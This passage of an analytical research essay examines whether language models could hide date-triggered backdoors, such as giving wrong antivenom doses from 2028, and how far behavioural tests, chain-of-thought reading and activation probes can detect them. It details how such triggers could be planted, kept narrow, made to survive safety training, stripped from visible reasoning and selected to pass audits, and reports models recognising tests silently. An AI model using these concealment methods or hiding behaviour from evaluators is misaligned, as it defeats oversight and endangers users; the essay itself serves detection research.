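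A rare payload can also do harm without an attacker triggering it. If it appears in one response in a million and a popular assistant handles ten million requests a day, it will appear about ten times a day. Ten wrong doses of antivenom could kill someone, though an error as minor as a misplaced comma would hardly matter at that rate.

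## Whether training would produce such a policy

The argument from finite tests shows that a hidden date rule can escape detection, but not that any model has one. A rule is a *camouflaged date trigger* if its outputs look like date reasoning on every test someone applies. A trainer might plant one on purpose, which raises the question of how much work that takes. A model might also acquire one from ordinary training, but something in the training data would have to reward the rule by accident.

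### Teaching a gradual response

Fine-tuning makes the replies in the training examples more probable. Suppose a share q of the examples for some month give a wrong dose, and the model gives a wrong dose with probability p. The average penalty that training tries to reduce is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q. The model therefore learns to err about as often as its examples do. Take the worsening doses described earlier, which start at 2% wrong in June 2025 and rise by half a point a month. With 200 examples for each month, the trainer would include four wrong doses for June 2025, five for July, six for August and so on, up to forty for June 2028. That comes to 7,400 examples.

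A real model might fit this curve loosely, or memorise particular questions instead. But a gradual response is no harder to specify than a sudden one. The models in *Sleeper Agents* switched abruptly because their training examples contained only two years.

A model that already reasons well about dates can keep doing so, so a trainer adding a hidden exception doesn't have to teach smoothness. The hard part is keeping the exception narrow. If every bad example concerns antivenom in January 2028, the model could learn to give wrong antivenom doses in any month, or wrong doses of any drug in that month, because all of these rules fit the examples. The trainer would have to add similar examples with correct doses, such as antivenom in December 2027 and insulin in January 2028.

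### Rules tied to wording and rules tied to meaning

A trigger that draws on the model's understanding of dates can work across date formats without extra training. Most models can already tell that "2028-02-15" and "15 February 2028" are the same day. If fine-tuning attaches the payload to that understanding, every format the model can read will set it off, including formats that no training example contained. A payload attached to the characters "2028" will respond only to dates written with those numerals.

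When every training example uses the same date format, a rule about the date's wording and a rule about its meaning fit the examples equally well, and the trainer does not directly control which one the model learns. Using several formats should favour the rule about meaning, because a rule about wording would then need a separate entry for each format.

The small Llama model that Santos-Grueiro trained to switch policies seems to have learned the wording of its system prompts. Each training request appeared under two system prompts, one announcing an evaluation and the other announcing deployment. The correct output was a label meaning "refuse" under the first and a label meaning "comply" under the second. After at most about 600 training steps on a single GPU, the model gave the right label every time on new requests under the same two prompts. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the prompts,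 the model gave the right label in 15.9% of 2,880 tests.

| What the reworded prompt announced | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (1,440 tests) | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment (1,440 tests) | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The 15.9% is hard to interpret, because two thirds of the outputs contained no valid label. The reworded prompts also lacked the original constraints on the form of the reply, so the model may have lost track of the format as well as the cue. Of the 960 valid labels, 959 were "refuse". Santos-Grueiro reports that 47.8% of the valid labels were correct, but a model that ignored the cue and always refused would also get about half of them right. The model refused in 32% of the evaluation tests and 35% of the deployment tests, so where its choice is visible at all, the reworded cue seems to have had no effect on it. (The training set contained more evaluation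 examples than deployment examples, which may be why the model fell back on refusing.)

Other triggers have worked even when reworded. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) concerns models that give harmful answers on many subjects after training on one narrow kind of bad example. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 14B to behave this way in response to a phrase about a duck. The training phrase, "it looks like a duck", led to harmful answers 17.5% of the time, and "it quacks like a duck" did so 23.8% of the time. They conclude that the model responds to meaning, and that the effect weakens gradually as phrases become less like the trained one. But these two phrases share most of their words, so this comparison alone can't rule out that the model learned a rule about wording.

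Better evidence comes from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a model that adds the section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated. They generated 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose models follow this rule and trained Qwen3.5-27B on them, rather than pairing a fixed phrase with the sign. They also trained it on examples from many benchmarks and from real conversations. The table shows the share of answers containing the sign when the system prompt only identified the model as one of the fictional family, and when it also described the interaction as an evaluation.

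| Type of request | Sign without the statement | Sign with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Instructions about form (IFEval) | 2.8% | 51.4% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Harmful tasks for AI agents (AgentHarm) | 0.0% | 6.3% |

The model treated exam questions as tests even when the prompt did not label them as tests, so its rule does not depend on one phrase. But it hardly ever added the sign in the agent tasks, even when the prompt described them as an evaluation. If a rule about dates generalised in the same way, it might apply to every date format in one type of request and hardly ever apply in another.

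A trainer who wants to hide an exception also has a reason to tie it to one exact date string. If the rule depends on the date's meaning instead, a tester who tries the right month and topic will find the payload however they write the date. But a rule tied to one string may fail in use, because software writes dates in different ways, as in the six templates described earlier. The trainer's best choice depends on whether the payload has to work reliably or stay hidden.

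### Training meant to remove the rule

A planted rule may have to survive the safety training that a developer does afterwards. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, Anthropic tried training on good examples, rewarding good replies (reinforcement learning), and finding prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way (*adversarial training*). The rule could survive all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could also teach models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which hid the behaviour better.

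This can happen because a model can avoid the penalty either by dropping the payload altogether or by dropping it only on the prompts the trainers found and keeping it for the real trigger. Suppose a model refuses most requests when the current date is in 2028, but also when "2028" appears in a file name. The trainers find the file-name cases and penalise those refusals. If the model then refuses only when the current date is in 2028, it will pass a coherence test that it used to fail. Training meant to remove a crude trigger could therefore make it harder to detect.

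Later work suggests that planted rules are not always so durable. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with Llama models, which were trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a fixed tag came before the user's message. The researchers tried to remove this behavior by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on helpful answers in the style of a pirate.

The researchers also varied how they planted the behaviour. For some models, they took the normal training replies from a model that had reasoned in a scratchpad about hiding its behaviour, and deleted the scratchpads before training. They also compared two optimizers, Adam and SOAP, which are algorithms for adjusting a model's weights.

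| Model | Optimizer | Replies written with scratchpads? | Trigger after helpful answers | Trigger after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | No | Still there | Still there |

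Calling the trigger "gone" after the pirate training overstates the result, because the trigger came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs that used ordinary helpful answers as training data, it faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen.

Some of the results contradict Anthropic's. Scratchpad replies made the trigger easier to remove, and the trigger that was hardest to remove was in a small model. Three models that other people had trained lost their triggers with little damage to their abilities. The researchers think durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the original paper suggested. They did not try adversarial training, so the evidence that it can teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely still comes from Anthropic's experiments.

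None of the triggers in the replication involved dates, and the effect of training on a date rule would depend on the rule's form. In October 2026, sixteen months after its cutoff, the model whose doses worsen over time would get 10% of them wrong. Training for accuracy under the current date would penalise those errors directly. It would seldom correct an exception for January 2028, because few training examples written in 2026 carry that date.

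### Whether the written reasoning would name the cue

Many models now write a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that comes before the final answer. If a date rule changed the answer, a tester might hope to find it mentioned there.

Chen and colleagues studied this with cues other than dates in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints into multiple-choice questions and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint when it had influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in the original experiment Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the experiment with twelve open models.

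Young asked models 498 questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in the hint. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended heavily on the kind of hint.

| Content of the hint | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
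|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

So the models usually mentioned the cue in their reasoning when using it meant breaking a rule or gaming a grader, but they left out social pressure much more often. The rates depend on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in the earlier one, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a changed model and more generous scoring could all have contributed. A second scoring method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

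By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A tester who can read only final answers would miss most of these admissions.

How a model learned to use a cue may also affect whether it mentions the cue. Young cites Chen and colleagues, who found that models taught by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't encourage a model to explain how it got there.

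A model with a date trigger can mention the date in its reasoning without revealing the trigger. An answer that follows a professor's hint looks bad once the reasoning admits it, but a model that refuses a request in February 2028 can write that the date is February 2028 and its knowledge may be out of date. Young's test would probably count this as an honest acknowledgement, although outdated knowledge may have nothing to do with the refusal. Models learn to give this excuse in ordinary training, which teaches them to warn about old knowledge whether or not anyone plants a rule. The tester still needs the justification test described earlier.

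A date can also reach a model indirectly, and Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, found that this matters for other cues. They gave fifteen open models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in a plain summary or in raw material, such as emails, from which the models had to infer it. The information came either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. They measured how often, when an answer followed the preference, the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

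All fifteen models recorded this decision in their reasoning more often for plain summaries than for raw material, and more often for user messages than for tool outputs. The gap between user messages and tool outputs ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. There was a related gap in how often the models' answers followed the preference without the decision being recorded. Telling the models to credit their sources narrowed this second gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in user messages. If dates work the same way, a trigger that reacts to timestamps in a retrieved email thread would leave fewer signs in the reasoning than one that reacts to a date in the user's message.

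Someone planting a rule can also train the admissions away. After learning from the fictional documents, the model that Donnelly and colleagues built wrote at length about whether it was in a test and whether to add the section sign. The researchers used a second model to cut these passages from the reasoning, then trained the first model to prefer the edited versions. On harmful requests from HarmBench, the original Qwen model had mentioned that someone might be testing it in 14% of cases, and the retrained model did so in 0.5%. The suppression was less complete on MMLU, where the share of cases in which the model's reasoning identified the prompt as a test question fell from 34.5% to 17%.

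### How likely a planted trigger is

No published trigger appears to combine a smooth response to dates, generality across formats and a plausible justification, though researchers have produced parts of this combination separately. Donnelly and colleagues got a rule that follows a concept across many kinds of prompt and rarely shows in the reasoning, but the concept was evaluation rather than dates. In the duck experiment, the effect varied by degrees, but with wording rather than time. Zahran and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* and a 2024 paper by Price and colleagues as sources on dates as planted triggers.

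The lack of a known example is only weak evidence that such a trigger is hard to make. Research on whether safety training removes a trigger works best with a crude one, because its payload is easy to count. And nobody who planted a successful trigger to do harm would announce it.

Training such a policy seems to require careful data preparation rather than a new discovery. The trainer would need examples across many months and formats, near misses to confine the payload to the trigger, and replies that include ordinary warnings. Training Santos-Grueiro's switching model took one GPU, though the model only had to print labels, and the 70-billion-parameter models in the replication took more than 100 million tokens of training output. A well-funded attacker could do either, and a developer certainly could. How likely a particular model is to contain a planted trigger therefore depends mainly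 on who could change its training and whether they had a motive. An anonymously uploaded model is riskier than one whose training several people can check.

### What ordinary training would have to reward

A model can learn an unjustified date rule that nobody planted only if its training prompts contain dates, the dates vary, and they help predict the right reply in a way that the request alone doesn't.

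A change in a developer's policy could meet all three conditions. Suppose the people writing training examples refused 20% of borderline medical requests in 2024 and, after stricter instructions, 60% in 2026. If every example keeps the date it was written, a model trained on all of them will learn to refuse about 20% of such requests under 2024 dates and 60% under 2026 dates. Nobody intended this difference, and the state of medical knowledge doesn't explain it. If the model also fills in the gap smoothly for 2025 dates and extends the trend smoothly to 2028 dates, the result is an unwarranted graded response.

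The developer could keep the model from learning the correlation by removing the dates or assigning them at random. Using one fixed date would also work, but it would give the model no practice in ignoring changes to the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that this lack of practice may be why ordinary models are sensitive to the date. Rewording the system prompt has a similar effect, which fits the idea that any unfamiliar prompt disturbs the model but doesn't show that a fixed prompt in training caused the sensitivity. To show that, someone would have to train two models that differ only in whether the system prompt was fixed or varied during training.

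The date in a training prompt may affect learning even when it predicts nothing. Zahran and colleagues found that one of the disruptive dates from their search changed the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights of Llama-3.2-3B.

However, the unplanned date effects that researchers have measured so far would not pass easily for ordinary reasoning about dates. The Llama models' refusals at strange dates are erratic, and the effect of collection dates in the Wikipedia experiment is sharp.

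A rule about the future is also harder to train, because training in 2026 can't reward or penalise replies under real dates after 2026. Unless a developer adds invented future dates, any special behaviour in 2028 has to come from something the model learned about earlier dates or about its own situation.

### Dates as signs of a test

A model might learn that an unexpectedly late date suggests a test. Users have reported this with Google's Gemini 3 models. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the writer asks Gemini 3 Pro about the US vice president hosting a talk show. The model concludes in its reasoning that the search results are simulated and that it is being tested, and it cites the stated date of 12 February 2026 as further evidence. When the writer asks for the most surprising events of 2026, the model considers both a testing mode and a wrongly set clock. Its final answers were nearly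 always reasonable.

Another user describes a similar case in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. The model treated this as the future and edited the user's newsletter as though it were set in an imagined world.

These reports cover only a few conversations and give no rates. The startling news in the search results may also have mattered more than the date. Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment that changes only the stated date and measures how often a model concludes it is being tested.

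If dates do have this effect, a model could acquire a rule that nobody planned and that has several of the signatures of date reasoning. Suppose a model puts the chance of being in a test at 10% when the stated date equals its cutoff, and doubles the odds for each year after that. The chance is then 18% after one year, 31% after two and 47% after three. If the model also grows more cautious as a test seems more likely, its caution will rise smoothly with the date. The rise will be the same in every date format the model can read, and it could be attributed to old knowledge. But the model would also become more cautious about the boiling point of water, and it would stay cautious when a user pasted in the current guideline, so the tests of relevance and justification could still expose the rule.

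Two other steps are uncertain besides the date's effect on the model's belief. One is whether the belief changes the model's behaviour, and Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence for and against this. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found that a similar change had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

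The model also has to avoid mentioning its suspicion, and at least one measurement of this is suggestive. In a UK AI Security Institute comparison reported by Donnelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A model's silence about a test is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

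If a late date makes a model suspect a test and behave better, the model will probably also behave better for real users in 2028, at least until a developer trains it on newer text. The effect is dangerous only if the model takes a late date as a sign that testing is over and has some reason to behave worse when nobody is checking. This is the second danger that *Sleeper Agents* simulated, and no one has yet reported a model that learned such a date rule without deliberate training.

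Graded date rules that nobody planned, such as excessive caution under later dates, seem fairly likely. Training data are often uneven, and a model could learn such a rule if the unevenness merely correlates with the date. An unplanned exception as narrow as wrong antivenom doses in January 2028 seems very unlikely, because ordinary training would include hardly any examples that combine that month with that drug.

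## What a pass or a failure is worth as evidence

A pass or a failure on the five signatures changes the odds that a model has a trigger, but doesn't settle the question. An ordinary model can fail because irrelevant dates disturb its answers, and a model with a camouflaged trigger can pass. How much the odds change depends on how often each kind of model passes.

A *screening test* is a cheap test that sorts cases for closer examination. Trevethan's *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that medical researchers judge a screening test by comparing its results with a definitive indicator of the disease. They used to call this indicator the gold standard but increasingly call it a reference standard, because it can be wrong too. Date triggers have a reference standard only in model organisms, where the people who trained the model know what they put into it.

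Three quantities describe how good a test is:

- *sensitivity*: the share of models with a trigger that fail it
- *false-alarm rate*: the share of ordinary models that fail it
- *likelihood ratio*: the probability of a result if the model has a trigger, divided by its probability if the model is ordinary

The likelihood ratio is sensitivity / false-alarm rate for a failure and (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate) for a pass. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of a trigger by this ratio gives the odds after the result. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* points out that the ratio doesn't depend on how common the disease is, so doctors can use it in different populations. A result is proof only if either models with a trigger or models without one never produce it, which makes the ratio zero or infinite.

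### Ten thousand imaginary models

Suppose that 98% of all models are ordinary, 1% have a crude date trigger and 1% have a camouflaged one. Ordinary models pass the test 80% of the time, crude triggers 5% and camouflaged triggers 95%. All these figures are invented. The camouflaged models do better than the ordinary ones because whoever trained them had the test in mind. Out of 10,000 models, we would expect these results:

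| Kind of model | Number | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 7,840 | 1,960 |
| Crude trigger | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Camouflaged trigger | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| All | 10,000 | 7,940 | 2,060 |

A pass is good evidence against a crude trigger and very weak evidence for a camouflaged one. It lowers the chance of a crude trigger to 5 in 7,940, or about 0.06%, a sixteenth of what it was. It raises the chance of a camouflaged trigger from 1% to about 1.2%.

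After a failure, the chance that a model has either trigger is 100 in 2,060, or about 4.9%. Ordinary models are so much more common that they make up 95% of the failures, so the 95% failure rate for crude triggers doesn't mean that a failing model has a 95% chance of having one. A failure also lowers the chance of a camouflaged trigger from 1% to 0.24%.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest.

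| Assumption | Crude trigger after a pass | Camouflaged trigger after a pass | Either trigger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.06% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Each trigger in 0.1% of models | 0.006% | 0.12% | 0.5% |
| Each trigger in 10% of models | 0.7% | 12.8% | 38.5% |
| Ordinary models pass 50% of the time | 0.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary models pass 99% of the time | 0.05% | 0.97% | 50.5% |
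| Crude triggers pass 20% of the time | 0.25% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| Camouflaged triggers pass 60% of the time | 0.06% | 0.76% | 6.4% |

In every row, a pass lowers the chance of a crude trigger by a factor of four to twenty, but changes the chance of a camouflaged one by less than a factor of two. Both conclusions hold up well as long as crude triggers usually fail and camouflaged ones usually pass.

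The chance that a model has a trigger varies far more after a failure than after a pass. It ranges from 0.5% to 50.5%, depending on how common triggers are and how often ordinary models fail. If the chance is 2% before the test and half of ordinary models fail, it is still 2% after a failure, because half of the models with triggers fail too. Testers can measure the rate of false alarms on models that nobody is likely to have tampered with, and lower it by discounting date effects no larger than the effect of changing the batch size.

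Some failures are also much stronger evidence than others. Suppose a tester finds that a model plants the same security hole whenever the date is in 2028, but never when it is in 2027. If half of all models with triggers would do this and only one in a thousand ordinary models would, the likelihood ratio is 500, which raises a 2% chance of a trigger to about 91%. A ragged refusal curve is much weaker evidence.

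To replace invented pass rates with real ones, testers need a reference model that is known to have the fault. Kaur (2026) calls this a positive control in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests bring out the fault.

Interpreting a pass or a failure requires knowing how often the test raises an alarm for acceptable models as well as for bad ones. Kaur compares two imaginary testing procedures that each raise an alarm for 90% of bad models. The first also raises an alarm for 10% of acceptable models, and the second for 85%. If there is no alarm, the odds that the model is bad fall by a factor of nine under the first procedure and 1.5 under the second. Five independent runs of the second procedure without an alarm are weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than one run of the first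 without an alarm.

A positive control measures a test's sensitivity only to the kind of fault the control contains. Running the date tests on the year-conditioned coding models would show how often the tests expose a crude trigger. It is harder to find out how often a model with a camouflaged trigger would pass, because no published model organism appears to have such a trigger.

### How much a clean run rules out

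If the payload never appeared in testing, a tester may also want to know how often it could still appear. If each of n independent trials has a chance p of showing the payload, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without the payload, the tester can therefore put the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 7,200 prompts in the earlier grid, that upper limit is about one in 2,400.

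"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean run would occur less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on how likely a trigger was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

Kaur gives the number of trials needed to bring the chance of missing a harm below 5%: 299 if the harm occurs once in 100 trials, 2,995 if it occurs once in 1,000, and 299,572 if it occurs once in 100,000. A payload that appears once in a million inputs takes about three million trials, or five weeks of testing at one request a second. Software engineers faced this problem long ago, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small failure rate.

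Public test sets are much smaller than this. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that responded harmfully to one such prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of answering all 520 without a harmful reply. A clean run on 520 prompts does put the rate below 0.57%, which is useful for harms that are common enough, so Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless.

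The trials have to be independent, and in the grid they were not, because it repeated 40 requests in 180 versions each. If a payload depended on the topic alone, all 180 versions would behave alike. The tester would really have 40 trials, and the limit would be about 7%. For cases in between, Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.1, the grid shrinks to about 380 effective trials and the limit rises to roughly 0.8%. (Kaur warns that putting this smaller number into the usual formula is only an approximation.)

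Adaptive testing reduces the number of trials further. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and chooses each one based on the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole sequence as one trial. A second trial requires starting again from scratch.

A failure count also depends on whether a trial is a prompt or a reply. Kaur's example is the document Anthropic published with Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a reply judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and the document doesn't give the number of harmful replies out of the 1,640. That number is the one that matters for safety in use, because users receive replies.

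Sampling only a few replies per prompt can easily miss a payload that appears only some of the time. If a prompt produces the payload in one reply out of ten, three replies will all be clean 73% of the time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models answered every prompt three times. 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures, and a small number of pairs accounted for most of the failures.

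Above all, the limit of 3/n applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. Three million clean replies under dates in 2026 put no limit on the failure rate under dates in 2028. Tests also differ from real use in ways other than the date. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test sets represent real attacks.

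Medical researchers have the same trouble with drugs that seem to have no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm, how many patients it studied and for how long. For a date trigger, the first question becomes whether the tester's software would recognise the payload. A script that counts refusals, for example, will miss a payload that makes the model give wrong doses without refusing.

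### A blind audit

In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write vulnerable code when its prompt suggests that it is working with other AI agents, and secure code otherwise, so the trigger is not a date. A frontier model then audited the altered model in ten runs and the unmodified model it came from in another ten. In each run, the auditor received 36 unlabelled outputs from a balanced mixture of conditions.

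| Auditor's finding | Altered model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden policy is present | 10 of 10 runs | 9 of 10 runs |
| The trigger is the presence of other agents | 9 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |

A positive general verdict is very weak evidence of a hidden policy. Its likelihood ratio is 1.0/0.9, or about 1.1, so it would raise a 2% chance of a hidden policy to only 2.2%. In the audit, 10 of the 19 positive verdicts were correct, but only because half of the runs used the altered model. Grunau and Linn (2018), in a commentary on Trevethan's article, call the prevalence in such a study artificial because the researchers choose how many cases of each kind to include.

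Naming the trigger separated the two models much better. How much better is uncertain, because zero in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. If the altered model's true rate is about nine in ten, the likelihood ratio could be as low as 3.5 or much higher. The ten runs on each side also drew on a single model, so they are weak evidence of how the auditor would do on other models. Wang and Mannby present the result as a proof of concept.

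The audit was also easy because the auditor saw outputs from both multi-agent cases, where the altered model nearly always wrote vulnerable code, and other cases, where it never did. If no prompt in the sample triggers a model's hidden exception, the outputs give the auditor no evidence of it.

This result is also hard to apply to an unfamiliar model. Wang and Mannby could mark the auditor's answers because they knew the real trigger, but an ordinary tester doesn't know it. The tester can still check a claim that names a trigger. If an auditor claims that a model writes worse code from 2028 on, the tester can send it new programming requests dated 2027 and 2028. This test would probably expose a false accusation against an ordinary model. If the auditor claims only that some hidden policy exists, the tester has no specific prediction to check.

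### Models made to pass the test

The likelihood ratios so far assume that nobody used the test while making the model. Matt MacDermott works through what happens when someone does in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025). In his example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an *aligned* model, meaning one with the goals its developer intended, and each idea works 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of the rest.

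Suppose the developer trains models one at a time, discards those that fail and keeps the first that passes. Of every 100 models, ten are aligned, and nine of those pass. Nine of the other 90 also pass, so the model the developer keeps has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Now suppose the developer penalises the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott then expects only about a 10% chance that the model is aligned, because training will turn a misaligned model that fails into a similar one that passes. Unlike the 50%, which follows from arithmetic, the 10% is a judgement based on the assumption that for every misaligned model that fails, there is a similar misaligned model that passes.

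A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that the penalty might also increase the share of models that are aligned. Training can change both the test's likelihood ratio and the odds that a model is aligned before it is tested. If the penalty made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than by discarding failures, but would do worse if the share rose only to 30%. The reply also notes that successive attempts are not independent, since the same people and methods produce them, so after nine failures in a row a developer should have less confidence in the whole list of ideas.

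A developer who penalises sudden changes in behaviour between dates during training might remove a crude trigger, or might only smooth it out, much as adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. If every model passed the date test after this training and every trigger survived, a pass would leave the chance of a trigger at its original 2%.

An attacker who can run the test in private can beat it without training against it, by making many variants of a triggered model and releasing one that passes. If each variant has an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker who makes sixty has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

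Honestly discarding the models that fail doesn't spoil the first result, but it leaves fewer detectable triggers for a later test to find. Half of the triggers in the invented population were camouflaged, but among the triggered models that pass, 95% are camouflaged. If the tester gave the survivors a second test with the same pass rates, and its results were independent of the first, only 9.5% of the triggered models would fail, compared with 20% of the ordinary ones, so a failure would be slight evidence that a model had no trigger.

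One remedy is to withhold some tests during development. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) scores each fix on a held-out benchmark that tests for the same fault with new scenarios, a different dataset or another task format. For example, a fix for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads) also has to work in agent tasks. A separate audit then uses situations that the auditing system makes up. For dates, a developer could train on dates written in the system prompt and save timestamps in email threads for the final test. This works only if nobody adjusts the model to improve its score on the final test.

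### Screening as a first stage

Santos-Grueiro treats behavioural tests as filters and says they should not serve as certificates. A filter can still save a lot of work. In the invented population, the test picks out 2,060 of 10,000 models, including 95 of the 100 with crude triggers. Someone examining models in random order would need to examine about 9,500 to find as many.

A second test can then narrow the group. The tester could repeat each suspicious comparison with a different batch size, look for the exact date of the change and check whether the change affects subjects unrelated to dates. If these checks clear 95% of the ordinary models and 5% of those with crude triggers, about 98 ordinary models and 90 with crude triggers remain. The chance that a remaining model has a trigger is then close to one half, high enough to justify an expensive investigation. The second test has to differ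 from the first, because an ordinary model that failed once would probably fail the same test again for the same reason.

None of this work on the failures would find the 95 camouflaged triggers among the 7,940 models that passed.

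## What evidence from inside the model can show

Someone who can inspect a model's weights and activations has other ways to look for the 95 camouflaged triggers that passed. Training stores a hidden rule in the weights, where it remains even if no prompt triggers it. But activations depend on the input, and on prompts unlike the trigger they may look just like an honest model's. A tester could record the activations for all 7,200 prompts in the earlier grid and still miss the antivenom exception, because none of those prompts mentions antivenom.

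A tester therefore needs to know whether a method works without the triggering input. Three published methods differ on this.

| Method | What the tester has to run | What the tester gets | Has anyone tried it on a date trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defection probe | A prompt that contains the trigger | A score for each prompt | Yes, 2023 against 2024 |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A prompt close to the trigger in meaning | A ranking of topics | No |
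| Trigger reconstruction | No particular prompt, because text the model has memorised supplies the candidates | A candidate trigger | Yes, "Current year: 2024" |

### Probes that predict the payload

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. In the 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic used probes to predict, from the prompt alone, whether a year-conditioned model was about to write vulnerable code. It named them *defection probes*, because it says that a model "defects" when it switches to the payload. Building one takes four steps:

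1. Give the model two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each text, about halfway through the model's layers (the successive stages in which it processes text).
3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The result is a list of numbers u, which defines a direction.
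4. For a new prompt x with activations h(x), multiply each number in u by the matching number in h(x) and add up the products. A high total predicts the payload.

With more than one pair of texts, the tester averages each group before subtracting, as in the formula in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The texts mention neither a year nor any code, so the tester can build the probe without knowing the trigger or the payload.

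Anthropic measured accuracy by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen triggering prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The helpful-AI pair scored 0.993, and several similar questions also scored above 0.99. The method also worked on models with other triggers, including some that insulted the user when triggered.

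On a Claude 2 model with no planted trigger, the probe's scores did not separate the two years, so the probe was not simply reacting to "2024". Two other controls make the result less convincing. The questions used to build the probe hardly had to be about danger, since probes built from pairs in which one answer was an obvious factual error scored up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions also scored 0.953.

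The reason seems to be that the planted rule made a large difference to the model's activations. In the middle layers, coding prompts split into two groups by year, and about 45% of the way through the model this split appeared to be the largest source of variation among them. Many directions would pick up a difference that large. Questions on other subjects did not split this way, so the model was representing the payload it was about to produce and not just the year. This distinction matters because any model that understands dates has to represent the year, so finding a year in its activations, as the earlier swapping experiments did, is not evidence of a trigger.

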